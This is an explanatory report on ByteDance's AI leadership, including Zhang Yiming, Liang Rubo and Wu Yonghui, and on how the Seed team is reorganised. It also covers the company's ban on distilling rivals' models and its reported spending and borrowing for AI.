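# ByteDance's leaders and their turn toward large models and AGI

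## Who leads ByteDance and its Seed research team?

ByteDance is a private technology company based in Beijing. Zhang Yiming founded it in 2012. It runs the short-video app Douyin in China and its counterpart TikTok abroad, and since August 2023 it has offered Doubao, an AI assistant for the Chinese market. Seed, a research team of about 1,000 people, develops the models behind Doubao. The company's stated long-term goal for Seed's research is artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at or above human level.

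Much of Seed's work concerns large language models. A large language model is a neural network that learns from very large amounts of text to predict and produce language, and it forms the core of a chatbot. It reads and produces tokens, small units of text or other data. Its parameters are the adjustable numbers inside it, and their count is the usual measure of its size. TechNode's *ByteDance reorganizes Seed foundation-model team amid reported 5 trillion-parameter model plans* (2026) mentions reports of early discussions at ByteDance about a model with more than 5 trillion parameters. Training happens in stages, and Seed's departments now follow them. In pre-training, the first and largest stage, the model learns from raw data. Post-training then shapes the model's skills and behaviour, partly through reinforcement learning, where the model improves through feedback and rewards.

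As of December 2026, Liang Rubo is ByteDance's chief executive, as The Information's company profile, *ByteDance*, also states. Wu Yonghui, a former Google researcher, heads Seed. Zhu Wenjia, Seed's first head, now works under Wu and runs post-training for chat models, while Qin Yujia runs post-training for models that do office work and coding. The information about posts inside Seed comes from press reports, which are reasonably consistent. In *事关AI大模型，字节罕见发声！*, written for the financial newspaper STAR Market Daily, 王 (2026) described Zhu on 5 December as a head of large-model post-training. Yicai Global's *ByteDance Trains AI Models on Chinese Chips, Shuns Shortcuts* (2026) more vaguely calls him a "senior executive at Seed". Zhang holds no executive post, though most accounts of the company's AI work begin with him.

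### The 2021 handover

In May 2021, Zhang (2021) announced in a letter to staff, which ByteDance also published, that he would step down as chief executive at the end of the year. He wrote that he had fallen short of his own objectives in new strategic opportunities, organisational management and social responsibility. He also warned that the heads of growing companies can spend their days listening to presentations and approving things, and end up relying on the company's existing ideas.

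His own example was machine learning. Before 2017 he had spent a lot of time following the field, but since then he had bookmarked technical articles without finding time to go deeper. In technology meetings, he wrote, "I actually struggle to keep up with the discussion," even though his company owed its success to applying machine learning to mobile and video products. This gave him a reason to leave daily management, which would free time for study.

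Zhang also wrote in the letter that he lacked some of the skills of an ideal manager, was not very social, and preferred analysing organisations to managing people. He thought Liang had the strengths he lacked. The two had met as students at Nankai University in northern China, according to Caixin Global's *Zhang Yiming, Founder of TikTok Parent ByteDance, to Step Down as CEO* (2021), and Liang had helped Zhang start an earlier company. As a co-founder of ByteDance, Liang finished Zhang's code for new systems and bought and installed servers in the early days. Liang's later posts included head of research and development, head of the workplace software Lark, and head of human resources. Liang's career is that of an organiser with an engineering background, and the letter does not present Liang as an AI specialist.

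Osawa, Zhang and Oster, in *ByteDance Investors Say CEO Change Is Reaction to Beijing’s Tech Crackdown*, reported a different explanation from two investors, who supported the change and saw it as a response to Chinese regulators' growing pressure on powerful technology companies. The letter does not mention regulators. Both explanations could be true, and a founder with political reasons to become less visible would have had little reason to publish them.

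### Zhang's influence without a title

Zhang stepped down as chief executive and chair, and by late 2021 he had no management title or board seat. The Information, citing people with knowledge of the matter, reported at the time that he still joined senior executives' virtual meetings and group chats and worked on long-term strategy. It also reported that his retreat had made decisions at ByteDance harder to follow from outside. The company is still hard to describe because the person who seems to set its direction in AI holds no formal position with powers an outsider could look up.

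Later press accounts say Zhang works closely with Seed. They describe monthly technical reviews with the team, but disagree on whether these began in 2024 or 2025. They also estimate that he spends about half his working time on Seed, which an outsider can hardly check. According to the Chinese business outlet LatePost, his recruiting included frequent meetings with AI researchers from the last quarter of 2023, some of them doctoral students who had yet to graduate. *ByteDance Sets Up AGI Research Team, Report Says* (Lv, 2025) cites LatePost's sources as saying that Zhang studies technical details and encourages researchers to take up fundamental questions. If that is right, he has spent these years working on the gap he admitted to in 2021.

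The most direct claim that Zhang has operational control comes from Bloomberg, which reported on 7 September 2026, citing unnamed people familiar with the matter, that he was personally overseeing a world model at ByteDance. A world model simulates physical surroundings and how things move and react in them. Developers hope to use such models for games and virtual reality, and to train robots and self-driving cars in simulation. Constantin (2026) summarises the plan in *ByteDance is preparing a real-time spatial video model under Zhang Yiming*. The model would build on Seedance, Seed's family of video-generation models, and let users create interactive worlds for live streams, short dramas and games. It would produce about 20 frames a second with a delay of roughly 0.05 seconds. It would run in the cloud, so that ByteDance's Pico headsets could be simpler and cheaper. 凤凰网科技's *字节跳动新AI模型曝光*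 (2026), a fuller Chinese summary of the same report, adds that Zhang was coordinating the business units involved and assigning computing power to the project.

Bloomberg's sources said a launch was possible as early as October, though one warned that the timing could change. ByteDance did not comment. Two days later, 李 (2026), in *OpenAI、Google、腾讯已兵临城下，世界模型*, reported that a person familiar with the matter called some of the market rumours inaccurate. The reports of Zhang's personal role therefore rely on anonymous sources and have not been officially confirmed. The project itself was known earlier, since The Information had reported in 2025 that Seed was working on a world model under Zhou Chang, one of its research leaders. In 2026, according to 字母榜's *通往AGI之路，字节要同时修两条* (2026), Wu told a Seed all-hands meeting that the team should release at least one world model as good as Google's Genie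 3 by the end of the year. World models came first among Seed's four priorities for the year. The same article cites a person close to Seed who said Wu had repeatedly complained in internal meetings that results in world models and robotics had fallen short. The article's guess that this is why Zhang stepped in is plausible.

### From the AI Lab to Seed

ByteDance began its AI research by setting up the AI Lab in 2016, when it used AI mainly to recommend articles and videos. The technology site Leiphone (雷峰网) published the fullest history, *29岁曾妍背后，字节正在组建一支怎样的AI军团？*, in December 2026, drawing heavily on LatePost. Before 2023, the lab had about 100 people working on language, but only about 10 of them studied large language models. ByteDance had the staff for a language-model programme years before ChatGPT, but nearly all of them worked on other things, mostly translation and improving existing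 products.

In 2023 ByteDance set up Seed to develop foundation models, the general-purpose models that products run on, and a separate team, Flow, to develop applications such as Doubao. It put Zhu Wenjia in charge of Seed. Zhu had a background in search and recommendation algorithms, joined ByteDance in 2015 and had been chief executive of Toutiao, the company's news app. He was a trusted internal manager who knew how to turn algorithms into popular products. For the research, ByteDance hired Jiang Lu, who had worked on video generation at Google, and Zhou Chang, a technical leader of Alibaba's Qwen models. In 2024 it also started Top Seed, a programme that offers outstanding new doctoral graduates at least a million yuan a year. Qin Yujia joined through the programme in July 2024 and worked on UI-TARS, a system that operates a computer by recognising the buttons and menus on the screen.

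In January 2025 Seed created Seed Edge, a part of the team for uncertain, long-range research on AGI. TechNode contrasted it with ByteDance's earlier habit of developing models quickly with fewer resources. On its recruitment page, *Seed Edge*, ByteDance Seed promises computing resources for each research project and long evaluation cycles, with no half-yearly reviews and no OKRs ("objectives and key results", the target-setting system ByteDance uses elsewhere). Research topics include models with long-term memory, models that keep learning while in use, and model designs that fit the hardware they run on.

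The approach has produced at least one good result. *字节Seed首次分享大模型技术思考和路线* (邓 and 张, 2026), an account of a public talk by Zhu, mentions Ouro, an open model that Seed Edge researchers released in October 2025. Ouro runs its data through the same group of network layers several times, which adds computation without adding layers. The idea drew more attention almost a year later, after reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra used a similar design. A quarterly review might well have stopped this kind of work, but one example does not settle whether researchers do better without targets.

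The other change was Wu's arrival in February 2025. Wu had joined Google in 2008, straight after his doctorate, and stayed for nearly 17 years, working on search ranking, then machine translation, then large models. In 2023 he became a vice president of research at Google DeepMind, where he worked on the Gemini models. At ByteDance he took over Seed's basic research. TechNode, citing the Chinese outlet Jiemian, likened his position to that of a chief scientist. Zhu remained in charge of applying the models. Several algorithm and technology leaders who had reported to Zhu began reporting to Wu, and both men reported to Liang.

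Seed absorbed the AI Lab around the same time. The lab's remaining groups, in AI for science, robotics and responsible AI, joined Wu's organisation, and Li Hang, a senior researcher from the lab, began reporting to Wu. In October 2025 Zhu, who had led Seed as Wu's equal, also began reporting to him. This left Wu, who had made his career in research, as the team's only head.

### What Wu changed

Wu began by talking individually with more than 100 core researchers, LatePost reported. He found plenty of talent but poor cooperation between groups. This was partly by design, because ByteDance has long assigned several teams to a new field at once and then backed whichever pulled ahead, which is how Douyin emerged. The method keeps options open when nobody knows what will work, but it suits large language models badly, because data, algorithms and computing infrastructure come from different teams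 and a fault in any of them can hold up the whole training run.

To address this, he sorted research into three tiers in 2025. Edge is for long-term exploration, Focus is for the next generation of models, and Base is for training and delivering current ones. Wu also pushed the groups to share code and data. Some teams that used to meet every three months began reporting monthly, and some core teams talked roughly every two weeks.

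The first hard test came within months, in the second half of 2025, when training became unstable as Seed scaled up its next Doubao model and for a time could hardly continue. Several teams spent about three months adjusting the model's architecture and training data, according to LatePost, and Doubao 2.0 came out just before the Chinese New Year of 2026. The delay alone is weak evidence about management, since an unstable run can have purely technical causes. But Gu Quanquan, a researcher who left in June 2026, told a LatePost podcast that people had proposed some technical solutions months earlier, and that the team returned to the original proposal after long discussion and checking. Gu's account suggests that Seed was slow to settle arguments even after Wu's first reforms, though it is one former employee's view, and checking an expensive decision is not always wasteful. The episode also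 suggests that Seed's teams could work together to repair a failing run.

A dispute over video models went more smoothly. 36Kr reported that at a team dinner in late 2025, Zeng Yan, a researcher then in her late twenties, argued for training a video model with at least 200 billion parameters. Colleagues worried about the cost of failure and preferred 100 billion. The question went to a formal review, where Wu and Zhou Chang both backed the larger model.

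In August 2026 Wu went further and reorganised the foundation-model team itself. Until then Seed had divided it by type of data, so that text, code, vision and reasoning each had people preparing data and people doing post-training. That had helped Seed catch up in many areas quickly, and it had also produced duplicate work. The new structure has four departments, whose heads all report to Wu:

| Department | Task |
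|---|---|
| Pretrain Data | Pre-training data for text, code, vision and speech, formerly the work of separate teams |
| Horizon RL | Reinforcement learning |
| Product Posttrain-Work | Post-training for office tasks, coding and AI agents, under Qin Yujia |
| Product Posttrain-Chat | Post-training for conversation in consumer products such as Doubao, under Zhu Wenjia |

The internal announcement gave merging similar work and reducing overlap as reasons. *曾妍的新论文，就是字节“10万亿”路线图*, a November 2026 commentary on TMTPost (钛媒体), gives two more. First, computing power had run short, and LatePost found that even ByteDance no longer had enough for many parallel lines of research. Second, Seed wants its next model to handle language, code, images and speech on one common base, so someone has to decide how much of each kind of data to include and when. The same commentary repeats unconfirmed foreign reports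 of a model with up to 10 trillion parameters, on which Zhang is reportedly working personally. At that scale a company can afford one attempt, perhaps two, and the old competition between teams becomes very expensive. The drawback of the new arrangement is that fewer competing teams inside the company can now expose a wrong choice by its leaders.

The reorganisation completed Zhu's formal demotion from head of all Seed in 2023 to head of one department, but he seems to have kept his standing. On 3 December 2026 he gave what 邓 and 张 call the first systematic public account by Seed's management of its technical thinking, including its refusal to train on rivals' outputs.

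### Hiring, shares and departures

Seed has been a separate unit within ByteDance from the beginning, its head reports to top management, and its members have their own incentive scheme, known as "Doubao shares", according to 邓 and 张. Colleagues elsewhere in the company call them "Seed lords", half teasing and half envious, 雷峰网 notes. Seed has also continued to hire from competitors, including Guo Daya, a researcher who had worked on DeepSeek's reasoning models.

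DoNews' *字节Seed* lists reports of seven core researchers leaving during 2025, several of them for Meta and Apple. By April 2026, more than 70 people had reportedly left within about a year, about 30 of them for Tencent. That is a modest share of a team of roughly 1,000, but Seed has also lost managers, including Huang Wenhao, who was in charge of evaluating its models and left in the autumn of 2026. According to 凤凰网科技's *字节Seed模型评测负责人黄文灏离职，或转身创业* (2026), he left after the creation in mid-October of a department called Model-Alignment & Preparedness, led by Yan Lin, who reports to Wu. The new department took on safety assessment and work with outside evaluators. ByteDance has tried to keep staff partly by raising the value of their options.

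Reports conflict over whether Zhou Chang has left ByteDance. By June 2026 his remit had grown to include Seed's robotics team. In August the reorganisation moved the vision-language research on which he had built his position into the language-model organisation. The Paper, a Shanghai news site, later reported his resignation, but 第一财经's *Seedance核心研发负责人周畅被曝离职？* (2026) reported that a person close to ByteDance denied on 26 October that he had left. Five days later Z Finance reported that he had left to found a company in "physical AI" (AI for robots and other machines) with money from a leading dollar fund. 凤凰网科技's *消息称字节Seed核心负责人周畅离职创业，方向物理AI* (2026) relayed that report without a response from ByteDance.

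By early December 字母榜's *张楠退场，字节“换血”抗焦虑* (2026) was treating Zhou's departure as fact and linking it to the loss of his team. 钛媒体 goes further, saying that Zhou lost a dispute over technical direction to Zeng Yan. Zhou wanted to start from language models and build one model that both understands and generates images and video, whereas Zeng started from video generation and put more faith in scale. 钛媒体 also quotes an insider who says that Zhou had planned to leave before and stayed each time, which may explain the October denial. 雷峰网 is more cautious, noting that public accounts conflict and that nobody has established a direct link with the reorganisation. Zhou has most likely left, but the reason is unclear, and the theory that he lost a dispute has to account for his support of Zeng's larger video model at a key moment.

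Zeng has gained the most from the change. She joined the AI Lab as a new graduate in 2021, led pre-training for Seedance, and has taken over a growing part of Zhou's work. Reports now describe her as Seedance's main leader, but ByteDance has not confirmed this.

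## What do the leaders say about AGI, and why do they refuse to copy rivals' models?

In a January 2024 speech, Liang complained that ByteDance's staff were "not sensitive enough to external changes" and had begun talking about ChatGPT only in 2023. ByteDance posted excerpts on its WeChat account, and *ByteDance CEO is mad at his employees for missing the AI wave* (Lim, 2024) quotes from them. Liang worried most that slow, inefficient work would make ByteDance a "mediocre organization", and he mentioned a task that staff had estimated at 1,000 working days and cut to 15 after a closer look.

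A year later, DeepSeek, a much smaller Chinese developer, gave Liang a more painful example when it released R1, a model that works through a long chain of written reasoning before it answers. By 28 January 2025 DeepSeek had passed Doubao as the most-used Chinese model. *ByteDance’s Slow AI Response Puts Chinese Internet Giant at a Disadvantage* (Lv, 2025) reports that Liang addressed the delay at an all-hands meeting on 13 February. He said that OpenAI had released a model of this kind the previous September, and that ByteDance had recognised the shift but reacted too slowly. For 2025 he set the goal of pursuing the upper limits of "intelligence" instead of chasing daily users for any one product. The leaders repeat that phrase, or something close to it, in later statements, and it is the nearest they come to saying what they want from AGI research.

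In January 2026, ByteDance's focus returned to a product when Liang named Doubao and its overseas counterpart, Dola, as the company's main goal for the year, according to Sun (2026), in *ByteDance CEO Says the Company's Primary Focus is Doubao/Dola AI*. He still put model quality first among the conditions for reaching that goal, and he described ByteDance's approach since its early recommendation systems as "trading computation for intelligence". He also argued that such opportunities come every 15 to 20 years and close faster each time. The contest over personal computers lasted more than a decade, but Apple and Android had won the smartphone market four years after the iPhone's launch in 2007.

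### Accepting a lag

Zhang and Wu held an all-hands meeting for Seed in late July 2026. *字节讨论训超5万亿参数模型*, a LatePost report, gives the fullest account (陈 and 高, 2026). Zhang told the team not to be too anxious, since training large models is hard, and said he could accept being behind the industry for a while if Seed aimed for the highest attainable intelligence and a place in the world's top tier. He called coding a key direction but warned the team against being led by one current trend. He praised Seedance for being distinctive and opposed distillation, which is training a model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model.

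The Information first reported Zhang's remarks, citing two employees. According to DoNews's summary, Zhang said ByteDance should sacrifice some short-term gains for longer-term goals, but he didn't explain what those goals were. The Paper, citing its own sources inside the company, reported that he asked for "long-termism and delayed gratification" instead of short-term leaderboard rankings, as translated in The Standard's *ByteDance founder tells staff to avoid AI distillation The Paper reports*. ByteDance published no transcript, but the three accounts agree on the substance.

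Liang repeated the message to the whole company on 6 August. According to Caixin's *ByteDance Accepts AI Gap, Sticks With In-House Models* (2026), he said Doubao remained competitive and Seedance was at the technical frontier, but ByteDance's language models had fallen further behind the leading foreign ones. The company would accept the lag and keep developing its own models. This patience is hard to reconcile with his January speech. If the window for a new technology now closes in about four years, as in his smartphone example, the contest that began with ChatGPT at the end of 2022 should be nearly over.

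On 3 December Zhu made the case in public, at a prize ceremony for young researchers, and Seed released the text the next day. 凤凰网科技's *字节Seed首次系统披露AGI路线* (2026) has the full version. Zhu expects AI to be more disruptive than the personal computer or the web, and perhaps as important as the scientific revolution of the 16th and 17th centuries. He said AGI could help cure diseases, find new materials and uncover physical laws, but he didn't define it or give a date. He admitted a fairly large gap between ByteDance and the leading American laboratories. By the second half of 2024 those laboratories had already bet on giving models more computation while they answer, and they then progressed faster in coding than Seed expected.

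### How distillation works

To distill a rival's model, developers first collect a large number of questions and tasks. They give these to the stronger model, either through its API (the interface through which software sends it requests) or on their own servers if the model is open-weight (anyone can download its parameters). They save the answers, preferably with the reasoning behind them, and throw out the bad ones. Finally, they train their own model to give those answers to the same questions. *ByteDance banned AI distillation in 2023, before it was useful* (Stan, 2026) describes the same procedure more briefly.

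Distillation saves time and computing power because the new model learns from reasoning that a better model has already worked out. In 2023 Stanford researchers needed only 52,000 examples generated by an OpenAI model to turn Meta's LLaMA into Alpaca, which followed instructions well and became a landmark for open AI research. Laboratories also routinely train small models on the outputs of their own larger ones. ByteDance refuses to distill other companies' models, but TechNode's *Zhang Yiming Says ByteDance’s Seed Team Won’t Rely on AI Distillation* (2026) pointed out that early reports did not describe a ban on all distillation.

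### Three arguments against it

According to 陈 and 高, Zhang argues that distillation copies abilities that Anthropic's Claude already has, so a team that relies on it can keep getting closer to Claude but will find it very hard to overtake it. This is convincing for a company that only imitates, but less so for one that uses distillation to catch up and then improves the model with its own reinforcement learning. Feedback from tests or the real world can teach a model abilities that Claude lacks. Zhang's conclusion therefore also depends on the claim that a team taking the shortcut will not learn how to make such improvements.

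Zhu made that claim in December and considered it more important than his other objection. If a team adds a few trillion tokens of good distilled data in post-training, the model improves quickly, but the team can no longer tell how good its pre-training was. As a hypothetical example, suppose Seed tries two pre-training recipes, A and B, and scores the finished models on a reasoning test that is accurate to within about two points.

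| Pre-training recipe | Score after post-training on Seed's own data | Score after adding distilled data |
|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 80 |
| B | 58 | 81 |

B is clearly better without distilled data, and the team learns something it can use in the next model. Adding distilled data raises both models' scores considerably, but the difference between them then falls within the test's margin of error. The team might choose A because it is cheaper, and then use the worse recipe in a much larger training run.

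A team can avoid this problem by comparing the two models before it adds the distilled data, or by maintaining a version without any. Seed did something similar in August 2025, when it released its open model Seed-OSS-36B in two base versions, one pre-trained with synthetic instruction data (examples written by a model) and one without, because such data might affect later research. *张一鸣亲自拍板* (胡, 2026) cites this as a sign that ByteDance's concern is genuine, and the release does predate the political row over distillation. It also shows that careful teams can still make a clean comparison if they do extra training runs. Zhu's argument is better understood as one about discipline, since few people will insist on those runs when a shortcut raises every score at once.

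His other objection is that distillation will lose its value. He expects models to do more of their thinking in latent space, using internal numerical states instead of readable text, which would leave outsiders with less reasoning to collect and make what remains stranger. Seed is itself working in this direction. Besides Ouro, it has developed Recycler, which reuses a model's internal states to avoid the information lost when the model reasons in words. The prediction is plausible, but by itself it gives little reason to avoid distillation now. If useful reasoning data will soon run out, a company that cared only about speed would collect as much as possible while it lasts. Outsiders will also still be able to copy final answers, even when they can't collect the reasoning behind them.

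雷峰网 adds an argument based on model collapse, the finding that models trained repeatedly on AI-generated text gradually lose rare knowledge. Seed can't rely heavily on this argument, because its plans require enormous amounts of synthetic data. It objects instead to data made by other companies, whose methods it doesn't know. 邓 and 张 report Zhu saying that a team that adds such data without knowing how it was made learns nothing about building its own.

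### The dispute inside Seed

Zhu conceded that distillation is the easiest way to release a strong model within months, and many at Seed wanted to use it. 胡 describes three rounds of argument but warns that this sequence comes from a single outlet and that outsiders cannot check it.

The first proposal followed DeepSeek's R1 in January 2025. Some researchers wanted to use outputs from leading American models to repair specific weaknesses in reasoning, without changing Seed's own pre-training. The second came at the end of 2025, when American laboratories were installing Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which ByteDance could not buy. Supporters now described distillation as exchanging data for computing power. A rival has already done the computation needed to produce its model's reasoning, so a company short of chips could use that reasoning and save its own computing power for other work. This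 is probably the best case for distillation at ByteDance, because better research habits can't quickly remove the chip shortage.

The third round began with Kimi K3, an open-weight model of 2.8 trillion parameters that the Chinese start-up Moonshot AI released in July 2026. Moonshot had fewer people, less money and less computing power than Seed, but its language model was much stronger. Some staff suggested a compromise: Seed would distil only open-weight models, which have permissive licences and could run on its own servers. Zhang's remarks at the July meeting ended that discussion. Seed then explicitly banned distilling open-weight models too. 第一财经 reports that Seed checks for unusual API use and filters its data to stop researchers from privately using other companies' outputs.

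Employees told The Information that the refusal to copy rivals' models is one reason ByteDance's language models trail those of other Chinese laboratories. They are in a position to know, but how much it matters is unclear. ByteDance also started late, by Liang's account, and its rivals have made advances in model design and reinforcement learning that did not come from copying. Alibaba, whose Qwen models also outrank Seed's, says it does not train on the outputs of proprietary models.

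Zhu said ByteDance is not certain to reach the world's leading level. He said the company could end up in a very passive position or "pay a heavy price" if it falls behind while insisting on its own research.

### TikTok and the 2023 episode

The Information reported a more practical reason for the ban. Two employees at the July meeting traced it to TikTok, according to Shopifreaks' *ByteDance founder Zhang Yiming rules out distillation on its AI models* (2026). ByteDance still runs TikTok's commercial business worldwide, and training on American models' outputs would invite new scrutiny from Washington. By then, Anthropic had already accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using roughly 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, and had made a similar accusation against Alibaba. Stan notes that ByteDance was the only major Chinese lab Anthropic had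 not accused. In July the US Treasury secretary threatened sanctions.

On 6 August, Liang called a report that outside pressure lay behind the policy "瞎猜" (pure speculation), according to 每日经济新闻's *张一鸣定调后，字节开了一场全员会！* (2026). He said the real reason was that the company wanted the team to delay gratification and build a strong technical foundation, which he called crucial for achieving AGI in the long run. A chief executive with a large business exposed to American regulators would probably say this whether or not it was true, so his denial is weak evidence on its own.

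Two facts support 胡. First, the ban includes Chinese open-weight models, and he argues that distilling those would carry no risk of trouble with the US government. That goes a little too far, since the White House had just accused Moonshot of distilling an Anthropic model into Kimi K3. Outside researchers doubted the accusation, but a ByteDance model trained on K3 could still have been drawn into the dispute. Second, Pekingnology's *ByteDance’s Ban on Distilling Rival AI Models unrelated to U.S. regulatory concern* relays a Chinese report that ByteDance began restricting rivals' outputs in 2023, long before the US government was concerned about distillation. However, an early rule may have reflected OpenAI's terms of use. The technical motive is probably sincere, given what ByteDance gives up under the policy, and TikTok gave the company another reason to enforce it strictly.

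The early date also needs a qualification, because ByteDance has not always abstained. In December 2023 The Verge reported that the company had secretly used OpenAI's technology to develop its own language model, in a project called Project Seed, and that this breached OpenAI's terms. Employees had discussed on Lark how to "desensitise" the data, and an unnamed person with first-hand knowledge said the company mostly wanted to avoid getting caught. ByteDance replied that it had used GPT-generated data for annotation early in the project and removed it from the training data around mid-2023. OpenAI suspended the company's account but said ByteDance's use of the API was small. The Verge, however, wrote that the project often reached its usage limit.

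ByteDance's internal rule against putting GPT's outputs into training data dates from April 2023, a few months before the clean-up that the company described. An unnamed executive at another large Chinese company told 雷峰网 that ByteDance distilled at first and that Zhang later changed course. A ban can cover only what researchers do deliberately, because the web is full of AI-written text and any laboratory that collects it takes in some of its rivals' outputs. In 2026, developers found that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 sometimes answered that it was Qwen when they asked in Chinese which model it was.

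### Scale as the alternative

ByteDance is trying to close the gap with a much larger model. Zhu cited the "Bitter Lesson", the computer scientist Richard Sutton's argument that general methods using more computation eventually beat hand-made ones. Small models may do well on everyday tasks, Zhu said, but a large one can learn from the rare, valuable signals in its training data and handle unusual problems. Because this takes so much computing power and data, ByteDance has not invested in any other company that makes general-purpose models. It keeps the money for Seed, so it has no stake in a competitor that might succeed if Seed fails.

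Zhu said only that the next model would be larger. It would be about 1.8 times the size of Kimi K3 if it had the reported 5 trillion parameters, or about 3.6 times if it had the 10 trillion that 雷峰网 attributes to the Financial Times. According to 陈 and 高, Xiang Liang, who heads Seed's foundation work, would lead the project with Shen Ke, who runs pre-training data for language models. In August, a release was still not guaranteed. The plan was to overtake competitors with a larger model instead of chasing them at the current size. One person close to Seed compared this to a gamble.

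A bigger model also needs far more data. Zhu cited an industry guess that the leading American laboratories pre-train on close to 200 trillion tokens, several times what Chinese companies use, and that at least half of these are synthetic. Making 100 trillion usable synthetic tokens may require generating about 1,000 trillion. If better methods let a laboratory keep one token in five instead of one in ten, it would need to generate only 500 trillion, using less computing power. Know-how in producing and filtering data can therefore save a lot of hardware, which fits Zhu's argument for learning to do it in-house.

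The ban makes this task harder, however, because American laboratories can write their synthetic data with the best models in the world, while Seed has to use its own, weaker ones. Seed hopes to compensate through efficiency, where its research has a good record. In 2024 it released VeRL, now one of the main open tools for reinforcement learning on large models. Late that year it proposed Hyper-Connections, which widens the path that carries information between a network's layers. This made one type of model learn 1.8 times as fast, according to Zhu's figures. DeepSeek developed the idea further and used it in its V4 model. Zhu says distillation would discourage this kind of work, though a company can do both.

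### Video and language

Seedance is ByteDance's best evidence that a large bet can succeed. In 2025 most developers of video models thought that further pre-training would bring little improvement and shifted to post-training. Kuaishou, Douyin's main Chinese rival in short video, tried a larger model and gave up. Seed spent nearly a year on pre-training and built Seedance 2.0 with 200 billion parameters, the size that Zeng had argued for. 陈 and 高 write that after its release in February 2026 it quickly gained a reputation as the strongest video model in the world.

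Seed 2.0, the language model released the same month, had a muted reception. It was praised inside the company for handling the rush of new Doubao users over the Chinese New Year, but the Chinese developer Zhipu released GLM-5 at almost the same time, and GLM-5 was clearly better at coding. In August the testing company Artificial Analysis ranked Kimi K3 second in the world, Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 fourth, Zhipu's GLM 5.2 seventh and DeepSeek's V4 Flash eighth. ByteDance's Seed 2.1 Pro came 21st, according to 雷峰网. One ranking can mislead about a single model, but Liang's admission that week supports this one.

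ByteDance's success in video may not carry over to language models. Seedance won partly because its competitors had given up on scale, but language model developers are still pursuing it. Elon Musk's xAI, for example, has talked of a 6-trillion-parameter model, so the 5 trillion parameters Seed plans may not be unusual by the time it finishes. ByteDance also owns two of the world's largest collections of short video, whereas American laboratories get more of the valuable user data for coding and office work. Seedance's core algorithm team has only a little over ten people, while a language model of the planned size needs far more varied data, much more engineering, and close cooperation between departments, which was Seed's weak point when Wu arrived.

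## How much is ByteDance spending on AI, and what does it get in return?

Most of ByteDance's spending on AI is capital spending, meaning money spent on lasting assets, here mainly data centres and AI chips. The company does not publish the amount, so the available figures come from unnamed people who spoke to a few news organisations. SiliconANGLE's *TiKTok parent ByteDance to beef up AI infrastructure spending to $23B* (2025) relays what the Financial Times learned in December 2025. In May 2026, Feng and Jiang's South China Morning Post article *ByteDance raises 2026 capex by at least 25% amid AI boom* (2026) gave a higher figure. Within weeks, Bloomberg's *ByteDance Weighs Capex of as Much as $70 Billion in AI Push* (2026) gave a much higher one. Aesop Academy (2026), a weaker source, and Outlook Business' *TikTok Parent ByteDance Eyes Record $20 Bn Loan for AI Expansion* repeat further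 figures from Bloomberg.

| Reported | For the year | Amount | Source | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | 2025 | $12 billion | Financial Times | Plan, which ByteDance denied |
| December 2025 | 2025 | About 150 billion yuan ($22 billion) | SiliconANGLE, from the Financial Times | Estimate of money spent |
| December 2025 | 2026 | 160 billion yuan ($23 billion) | SiliconANGLE, from the Financial Times | Preliminary plan |
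| 9 May 2026 | 2026 | Over 200 billion yuan ($30 billion) | Feng and Jiang | Raised plan |
| Late May 2026 | 2025 | About $25 billion | Aesop Academy, from Bloomberg | Estimate of money spent |
| 27 May 2026 | 2026 | Up to $70 billion | Bloomberg | Under discussion |
| June 2026 | 2027 | Up to $100 billion | Outlook Business, from Bloomberg | Possible if business conditions stay favourable |

Only the 2025 estimates of $22 billion and $25 billion describe money ByteDance had spent, and the lower one was made before the year ended. In May 2026, Bloomberg reported that spending for 2026 could be as high as $70 billion, more than twice the amount the South China Morning Post had reported 18 days earlier. Both reports can be right, because the Post's figure was a minimum and Bloomberg's was a maximum. In early September, press accounts still described the $70 billion as under consideration, so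 ByteDance's 2026 spending could fall anywhere between about $30 billion and $70 billion.

Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta expect to spend up to $725 billion in total in 2026, according to Bianews' *字节跳动获近300亿美元贷款，为今年亚洲第二大美元贷款* (2026). That averages about $181 billion each, so ByteDance would remain well behind them even if it spent $70 billion.

### Profit and borrowing

Bloomberg's sources said ByteDance would pay for much of this spending from its 2025 profit of roughly $50 billion. Spending of $70 billion would exceed that profit by about $20 billion.

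But profit is only a rough guide to the cash a company can spend. If ByteDance buys $10 billion of servers that should last five years, it pays the $10 billion at once, but its accounts take only $2 billion a year off profit. A company that is building quickly therefore has less cash left than it reports in profit. The cash ByteDance can spend also depends on any savings from earlier years and any other commitments.

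The company also sought a loan of about $20 billion in June 2026, and raised the amount to $29.6 billion because banks offered so much, according to 丁 (2026), in *银行“抢着借钱”，字节贷款近2000亿搞AI？*. ByteDance signed the agreement in September. 信報's *字節跳動2300億貸款據報獲28銀行參與*, citing Bloomberg, reported that 28 banks took part and that 15 Chinese banks were lending $18.9 billion, or 64% of the total.

The loan runs for three years, and ByteDance can extend it to five. The starting interest rate is 0.68 percentage points above SOFR, the benchmark for overnight borrowing in dollars. ByteDance's previous loan abroad started at 0.85 points above it, so lenders evidently see little risk. The loan's stated purpose is general corporate spending, though a source close to the company told Caixin that it would fund ByteDance's AI ambitions. ByteDance has also raised $6 billion by selling Moonton, its main games business.

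ByteDance's net profit fell by a single-digit percentage to $20 billion in the first half of 2026, while revenue rose by about 30%. These figures come from three people with knowledge of the results, cited in The Information's *ByteDance’s First-Half Profit Drops to $20 Billion, Weighed Down by AI Spending*. Profit was about 16.7% of revenue in those six months, compared with 21% in 2024 and 26% in 2023, according to 凤凰网科技's *因加大AI投入，字节跳动2026上半年净利润下降* (2026), which summarises The Information's reporting. ByteDance did not comment.

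Doubling the first-half profit gives $40 billion for 2026, which is $30 billion less than the highest spending figure. That gap is almost exactly the size of the loan. The real gap would probably be smaller, because the second half of the year seems to be stronger. If the 2025 figures are right, ByteDance earned at most about $22 billion in the first half of that year and at least $28 billion in the second. So the company can probably afford even its largest plan for 2026, but spending $100 billion in 2027 would take much higher profits or more debt.

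Few of its Chinese competitors have this choice. *China’s AI financing gap* (Stan, 2026) quotes DeepSeek's founder as saying, "We simply can’t afford to train the largest models."

### Chips and data centres

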